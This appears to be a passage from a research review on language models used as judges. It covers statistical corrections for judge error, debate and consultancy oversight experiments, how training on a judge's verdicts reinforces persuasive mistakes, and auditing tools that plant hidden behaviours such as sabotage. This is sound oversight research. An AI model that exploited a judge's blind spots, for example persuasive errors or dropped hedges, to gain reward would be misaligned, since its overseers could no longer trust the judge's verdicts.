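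Suppose the judge flags 30% of model A's replies as lies. In a sample of 200 replies, people find that 21% are lies, while the judge flags 31%. The judge is 10 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 10 = 20%.

The same sum can be written as 21 + (30 − 31). In this form, the estimate starts from the human rate and uses the judge to adjust for an unlucky sample. The judge flagged slightly more replies in the sample than in the large set, so the sample probably contained slightly too many lies. A weight, λ, controls how far to trust that adjustment:

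estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The improved version, PPI++, uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For model A that is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 20.4%. As J falls towards zero, λ does too, so the method relies increasingly on the human labels instead of magnifying the judge's noise.

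The next table compares the methods for model A, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and a very large number of judge verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±4.2 points |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a worse estimate than using the human labels alone, because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence of how often model A lies. If people have already labelled a random sample of a model's replies, prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

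The Rogan–Gladen correction is better when the labelled replies have a different mix of lies and honest answers from the replies being scored. Suppose half the calibration set is lies. The judge would flag 52.5% of it, only 2.5 points too many, because its missed lies would offset most of its false alarms. With λ = 1, prediction-powered inference would subtract those 2.5 points from 30% and report 27.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 20%.

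Prediction-powered inference did best in Fiedler's tests, but it was not always accurate. In biology, it put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval, to between 9.0 and 19.5 points, but only lowered the estimate to 14.2. This may have happened because the labelled answers differed from the rest, a problem that Fiedler warns J would not reveal.

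### How many human labels can a judge save?

For model A, 200 labels plus the judge were as good as 350 labels without it, a gain of 1.75 times. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how large this gain can be. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then:

largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people no more often than the judged model is right. The gain is then at most 2, so the judge can save no more than half of the human labels, however many answers it grades.

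The proof assumes that verdicts and labels are either right or wrong, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the method is unbiased, meaning that it gives the true score on average. It also assumes that the judge agrees with people at least half the time. The researchers describe the condition on the judge as the usual situation at the frontier, where a new model is likely to be better than the older model that judges it.

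That condition is easier to meet than it sounds. A judge that accepts every answer agrees with people exactly as often as the judged model is right, so the limit applies to any judge that agrees with people no more often than that. If the judges in the Singapore study have a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, they would agree with the experts on 90.7% of items, while a judge that accepts every answer would agree on 92.5%. Using such judges would give a gain of about 1.06, which saves roughly 6% of the labels.

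High agreement with people doesn't protect a ranking either. Dorner and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, a judge with 85% agreement can reliably rank only models more than 30 points apart. They also describe a way for rankings to reverse completely. Suppose a judge answers 840 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and accepts whatever matches its own answers. Two stronger models get all of those 840 right as well as some of the other 160:

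| | True accuracy | Accuracy reported by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on 60 more questions than the judge | 90% | 94% |
| Model right on 110 more questions than the judge | 95% | 89% |

Each time a model corrects one of the judge's mistakes, it loses a point.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible gain stayed below 2 except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the possible gain a little, to slightly above 2 for one stronger model, Llama 3 70B. On MMLU, the gain was often well below 2.

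A judge can save more when judging is much easier than answering. For example, a judge given a reliable reference answer may agree with people far more often than the judged model answers correctly. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. This matters for honesty tests, where identifying what a reply claims may be easier than getting the facts right.

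Researchers can also accept a little bias in return for a steadier estimate, a case the proof doesn't cover. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but allow only error rates that are plausible given the human labels. The allowed range narrows as people label more answers. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Estimating separate error rates for verdicts on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. The largest gains came when labels were scarce.

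These methods all treat the human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if people make mistakes, the measured sensitivity and specificity describe the judge's agreement with people, not its accuracy. Suppose model A's true lying rate is 20%, and people miss a tenth of its lies, with their misses unrelated to the judge's. The correction will then give a lying rate of 18%, the same as if people had labelled everything themselves. Researchers can undo this error if they know how often people err and if people and the judge make unrelated mistakes, but not if a persuasive lie fools both.

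### From corrected totals to corrected verdicts

A corrected lying rate doesn't show which replies are lies, which is a problem when the judge's verdicts serve as labels for testing a hallucination detector. Inverting the formula that Santilli and colleagues proved can correct the detector's AUROC, but not if the judge and the detector share a bias, such as one against long answers.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to correct each verdict. When a judge gives an 80% probability that people will prefer an answer, they should prefer it 80% of the time, and this should hold separately for long answers, answers shown first and answers from the judge's own model family. The method uses human labels to find where the judge is too confident or not confident enough, then adjusts the judge's confidence. It doesn't need a list of biases, because it looks for patterns in embeddings of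 the two answers.

On five sets of human preferences, the method reduced calibration errors linked to position by a median of 64%, to length by 60% and to model family by 46%. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4.6 points on average. Giving the method information such as which answer was longer cut the remaining length error by about a third.

All of these tests were about preference. If voters favor long answers, a judge calibrated on their votes will learn to favor them too. Labels of truth could in principle replace the votes, but calibration still would not correct a bias that the embeddings don't capture.

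### What bounds can offer

When researchers can't label enough of a model's replies, they may still know roughly how inaccurate the judge could be. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains how to turn limits on the judge's sensitivity and specificity into limits on the true rate. Suppose researchers know only that both are between 0.85 and 0.95. A reported lying rate of 30% could then mean a true rate anywhere from 19% to 31%, which is too wide a range to separate models A and B. A reported rate of 50% would mean a true rate between 44% and 56%, so a model with that score clearly lies more than A or B.

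More verdicts from the same judge will not narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty is about the judge. Adding other judges may not help much either. Older statistical methods can estimate several raters' error rates without knowing the correct answers, but they typically assume that the raters make mistakes independently, and model judges often make the same mistakes.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. A judge's error rates can depend on the record of steps it reads, so rates measured on one agent may be wrong for another. The paper recommends correcting a score only when the labelled examples cover the agent being tested and the judge is informative, and otherwise reporting a range. For rankings, it recommends listing every place each agent could hold. The researchers have not yet tried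 the full procedure on real agents with live model judges.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a weaker guarantee. They measure how much a judge's scores move when something irrelevant changes, such as formatting, then pull the scores towards the middle and add random noise. This makes it unlikely that a typical change of that kind will shift the results by more than a chosen amount. With four judges on a benchmark of 500 chatbot questions, the adjusted scores correlated with the originals at 0.61 to 0.99. The guarantee covers average changes, not the worst possible one. It also limits only how much the scores move, so a judge that accepts a popular misconception however it is formatted would go on accepting it.

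## What must be tested before a model judge can be used for oversight?

A judge used for oversight needs stricter testing than one that scores a benchmark, because people may act on its verdicts, or train a model on them, without being able to check them. Scalable oversight is the search for ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the problem as a weaker overseer supervising a stronger system.

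In many experiments the weaker overseer is also a language model, because human judges are slow and expensive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used more than a thousand hours of annotators' time to collect human verdicts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) replaced people with models, which allowed about 5 million model calls across nine tasks. But the judge's biases then become part of the experiment. If the judge favours long arguments, a method of oversight that produces long arguments will look better than it is.

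### Debate and consultancy

In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge questions it before deciding whether to accept that answer. The judge is in a similar position to a person deciding whether to trust a chatbot. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and respond to each other over several rounds before the judge picks one. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent can point out its flaws.

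Khan and colleagues tested both methods with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges could not. A program marked which quotations came from the story. Five language models took turns as debaters and consultants, and the table gives the results for the most persuasive, GPT-4-Turbo.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
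| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate beat consultancy by 22 points with model judges and by 10 with human judges. Testing with model judges correctly showed that debate was better, but it made the advantage look more than twice as large as it was with people, because a lone consultant misled the models far more often than it misled people.

Khan and colleagues controlled for several biases. They ran the model judges on each debate with the answers in both orders, and capped transcripts at 900 words for both methods because GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments. In the debates behind these figures, copies of the same model argued both sides, so self-preference could not favour either side. The judges still sometimes believed quotations that the program had marked as unverified, and GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed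 when the answers changed places.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

When the story is hidden from the judge, debaters can help simply by quoting it. But a stronger AI system may know more or reason better than its overseer, and quotations cannot make up for that. Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic, science and other subjects where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

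Debate again beat consultancy on every kind of task. It clearly beat the harder baseline, a judge answering the question alone, only when the judge could not see the source. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and Gemma 7B did better alone.

Kenton and colleagues randomized which answer came first. Their judges often favoured one position, especially in debate. Running both orders did not change average accuracy, but random order would give the same average even if the bias caused errors. They also report that when Khan and colleagues ran debates in a single order, the correct answer always came first, which would raise the measured accuracy of any judge that prefers the first position. Self-preference may have affected Kenton and colleagues' own results, because the Gemini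 judges rated GPT-3.5 as a weaker debater than expected from its general ability.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and dropped the assigned positions. A model called the proposer solves a problem and defends its solution, and a judge decides whether the solution is right. In debate, a critic also says whether it agrees with the solution and why. Consultancy has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems, checked by running tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where an answer must match the correct grid exactly.

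They measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores on correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. They also reviewed written verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which it had done so.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
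|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. The two judges that gained nothing tended to summarize what the critic had said. There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the results don't establish which condition matters more.

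Debate's gain over consultancy also depended heavily on the judge. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B and kept the same transcripts, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 for debate, which cut the gain from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. The simpler prompt made gpt-oss-20B worse at judging, partly because it produced more verdicts that the software could not read. The measured benefit of an oversight method therefore depends partly on the judge and prompt used to test it.

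On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and debate, so extra text alone does not explain the benefit of a critic. The judge rated one solution at a time, so there was no answer order to swap. But in all five pairings the judge came from the same model family as the proposer and critic. A preference for its own family could create the gain only if it affected debate and consultancy differently, but it could easily affect how often the judge accepted wrong solutions under either method.

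### Training on a judge's verdicts

In ordinary evaluation, researchers can usually label a sample of answers and find the judge's errors. This becomes harder as the judged model improves, because few people can label answers to the most difficult questions. Unell, Boneh and colleagues note in *Metric Match* (2026) that an expert oncologist's labels can cost up to $500 an hour. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half. For unsolved problems, labels may not be available at all.

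A judge's errors matter even more when its verdicts are used to train a model, because training then rewards the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, 15% are obviously wrong and 5% are persuasively wrong. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 90% of the persuasively wrong ones. In each round of training, the model learns to match the mix of answers that the judge accepted.

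| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Obvious mistakes | 15% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Persuasive mistakes | 5% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Share of all mistakes the judge catches | 70% | 30% | 13% |

The model improves, but it keeps making persuasive mistakes because the judge accepts them as often as correct answers. If the judge accepted them slightly more often than correct answers, they would become more common with every round. During training, the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.13, although the judge does not change. Correcting the scores obtained after one round of training with the judge's error rates from before training gives an estimated accuracy of 97%, but the true accuracy is 92%.

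Experiments without any training support the same conclusion. Khan and colleagues had models write several versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive, a crude substitute for training a model to win. This made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, because it improved the consultants' arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones.

Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants that argued for whichever answer they picked as correct. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, they picked correctly 84% of the time. The judge was about equally convinced by their right and wrong choices, so training on its verdicts would have reinforced the mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected wrong choices far more often, but it also rejected a few more right ones.

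### Known answers and harder questions

Researchers test oversight with questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021. It became known as sandwiching because the model being overseen is more capable than its overseers but less capable than the experts who can check the result. Most of these experiments replace the experts with an answer key.

The judge's score needs a floor and a ceiling to mean much. The floor is what the judge scores alone, and the ceiling is what it scores with all the evidence. Khan and colleagues report how much of that gap a method recovers:

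gap recovered = (score with the method − score alone) / (score with all the evidence − score alone)

The model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate raised its score from a baseline of 48% to 76%, which recovered (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63%, of the gap between the baseline and 92.5%. Consultancy recovered about 13%.

Results like these may not carry over to harder questions. The advantage of debate over answering alone mostly disappeared when Kenton and colleagues moved from stories hidden from the judge to problems the judge could see in full. According to Elasky and colleagues, *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that oversight succeeded less often in debate and three other oversight games as the supervised system grew stronger, though debate held up best.

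Mistakes that a model is told to make also seem easier to catch than its real ones. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, judges did worse against consultants that sincerely believed a wrong answer than against consultants told to defend one. The researchers attribute this to models making sincere mistakes on questions that are harder than average. If so, a test that plants errors at random will overstate how well the judge catches a model's real errors.

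The answer key used to test a judge can also be wrong. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate appeared to raise the share of wrong solutions that a judge accepted from 30%, when it saw only the solution, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues trace much of this to faulty tasks. One task asked for a series covering every day from one date through another, but its test was written for one day fewer. The judge accepted sensible solutions from two debaters, and both failed the test. An automated review flagged at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

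A more informative design would use mistakes that models really made, sort the questions by difficulty, and report the judge's error rates at each level. If specificity falls steadily as questions get harder, there is no good reason to assume it stops falling on harder questions that have no answer key.

### Does the verdict change when it should?

Most bias tests change something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers, and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that gave the same verdict to everything would pass all of these tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a judge must also change its verdict when the relevant content changes. They borrow the term "construct validity" from psychology, where it means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

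They describe each judge by two numbers:

- Invariance is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity is the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes.

The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim that a method may improve predictions in one river basin. A relevant edit can overstate this by widening the claim to all basins or by changing "may improve" to "consistently improves". Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, word order or level of formality. Three people labelled all 478 edits without knowing their purpose, and the researchers kept 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits.

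If a judge gives graded scores, moving the cut-off makes it stricter or more lenient, which trades invariance against sensitivity. Chen and colleagues compared seven judges at cut-offs where each had an invariance of at least 0.90. Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. Yet Llama 4 Scout would have ranked among the most reliable of the seven on ordinary bias tests.

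The judges detected 38% of the edits that widened a claim, 26% of those that made it more certain, and only 21% of the deleted hedges. Missing deleted hedges is a serious fault in a judge of honesty, because a model trained on its verdicts would lose little reward by dropping "may" and "in some cases". However, the seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, and the edits were deliberately slight. A judge may also detect a change but rate it too small to alter the verdict.

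Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in the benchmarks used to check judges. A program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the answer that people preferred in 67.4% of MT-Bench comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. Some of a judge's agreement with the benchmarks' labels could come from the same surface features, so a report of high agreement should also give the score of a program that uses only those features.

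### How often do researchers test their judges?

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 healthcare studies published between 2023 and 2026. Of these, 36 reported no test of the judge for bias. Three tested for position bias, two for self-preference and one for a preference for long answers. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the others typically had three.

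In 27 studies, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family. Li and colleagues warn that if a GPT model also wrote the text being judged, agreement between the two models may reflect gaps in knowledge that they share. Researchers may have run tests that they did not report, and other fields may do better. But only one of the 49 systems had reached everyday use, so there is still time to test most of them.

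Anthropic has published the most detailed check by an AI laboratory covered here. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that invents scenarios to bring out a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage, and has a judge score each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared 11 possible judges. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers acknowledge that they had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave both models an advantage.

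Forty conversations covering 12 behaviours means only three or four per behaviour, which is too few to estimate error rates. Even if a judge made no mistakes on all 40, its true error rate could be as high as 7%. The published check also gives no separate figures for each judged model.

Gupta and colleagues ran a second check on models with known faults. They used hidden instructions to give models ten unusual behaviours, and the tool separated nine of the altered models from the originals. The tenth behaviour was self-promotion, which the original model showed just as often. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a related method, the auditing game, in which one team builds a model with a known flaw and another team tries to find the flaw. Such checks show that a judge can detect a fault that somebody thought to plant, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect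 subtle faults that arise during training.

Anthropic has also used a broader tool, Petri, as part of its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model plays out test scenarios and a judge scores the results. People review the conversations the judge finds most worrying, so they can catch its false alarms but will rarely see the conversations it wrongly cleared. When Petri was released, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its judges often share an underlying model with the systems they assess and may inherit subtle biases.

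Later work used such scores to choose training methods. Anthropic had Claude search for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models and measured success on public benchmarks. On deception, the methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic then tested the best methods on benchmarks that Claude had not seen, on Petri and on larger models, and the improvements carried over. This is good evidence against overfitting to a single benchmark, but these tests would not reveal a bias shared by the judges behind the old and new benchmarks. Anthropic also calls evaluations like Petri only proxies for real misbehaviour.

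### A list of tests

The following list synthesizes the experiments on judges and is not an established standard. Each test uses items for which the researchers know the correct verdict.

| Test | What the judge should do | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the evidence that supports an answer | Stop calling the answer supported | It relies on its own beliefs or on how the answer sounds |
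| Change a relevant detail, such as a number, a name or a hedge | Change its verdict | It is not measuring what the researchers think it measures |
| Swap the order of the answers, speeches or possible grades | Keep its verdict | Position decides close cases |
| Pad or paraphrase the text without changing its meaning | Keep its verdict | It rewards length or style, and training on it would produce more of both |
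| Replace the reference answer with a false one | Follow the new reference | It overrides the answer key when it disagrees |
| Replace its own wrong answer with the same mistake by another model | Reject both | Accepting only its own version suggests self-preference, and accepting both suggests a shared mistake or an inability to judge the question |
| Measure sensitivity and specificity for each judged model | Make errors at similar rates for all of them | Rankings may be wrong, and one correction will not suit every model |
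| Repeat the tests after training, or after a change of judge or prompt | Give similar results | The earlier results no longer apply |

The first two tests guard against a judge that passes the others by ignoring the text. The swapped-reference test applies only when the judge's task is to follow a reference, because a judge that must decide for itself what is true should not follow a false reference.

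People should check a sample of the edits used to test a judge before counting a changed verdict as a failure, because it is harder than it looks to pad a sentence without changing its claim. Chen and colleagues at first padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which they took for harmless filler. In 67% of cases in the first batch, most of the human readers thought the padding had changed the claim. Saying that something is well known is itself a claim, so a judge that changed its verdict on those sentences would have been right.

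Most of these tests need few labelled items, since one item can yield many edited versions. Measuring error rates for each judged model requires more. If a judge's specificity is 0.85 for one model and 0.95 for another, a test with 50 truly wrong answers from each model could easily miss the 10-point difference, because the margin of error is nearly 12 points. With 200 from each, the margin falls to about 6 points.

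Careful sampling can save some of this work. Metric Match uses other models to label all the items, then picks a small sample in which the judge agrees with those models about as often as it does overall. People label only that sample. Unell and colleagues found that this lowered the error in the estimated reliability by 18.7% on average compared with random sampling. But the method estimates only how well the judge's scores correlate with people's, not the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

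The pass mark should depend on how small a difference the judge must detect. If padding raises scores by three points, the judge can still separate two models that are 20 points apart, but not two that are two points apart.

### When a biased judge is still useful

A judge that fails some of these tests may still be better than the alternatives. People also disagree, especially on hard questions, so requiring perfect agreement would rule out human judges too. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by physicians, agreement between a model judge and physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 among the physicians themselves.

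A flawed judge is most useful when people check the conversations it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a lie, and a judge flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag 575 conversations, of which 80 contain a lie and 495 are false alarms that readers can dismiss. If people instead read 575 conversations chosen at random, they would expect to find about six that contain a lie.

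The 20 lies the judge missed are a greater concern. They are spread among the 9,425 conversations it cleared, so a random sample of 500 of those would contain only about one. If the judge misses a particular kind of lie, perhaps because it shares the belief behind it, the readers may never learn that this kind exists. Reading some cleared conversations is still worthwhile, and so is using a second judge that makes different mistakes.

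Biased judges can also compare models when the differences between the models are large or when the judge's errors affect all of them equally. Training is the riskiest use, but a partly biased judge can still help. In the invented example, two rounds of training raised accuracy from 80% to 94%. Nearly all the remaining mistakes were ones the judge could not recognize, so further progress would have required better evidence, a critic that catches what the judge misses, or people, rather than more verdicts from the same judge.
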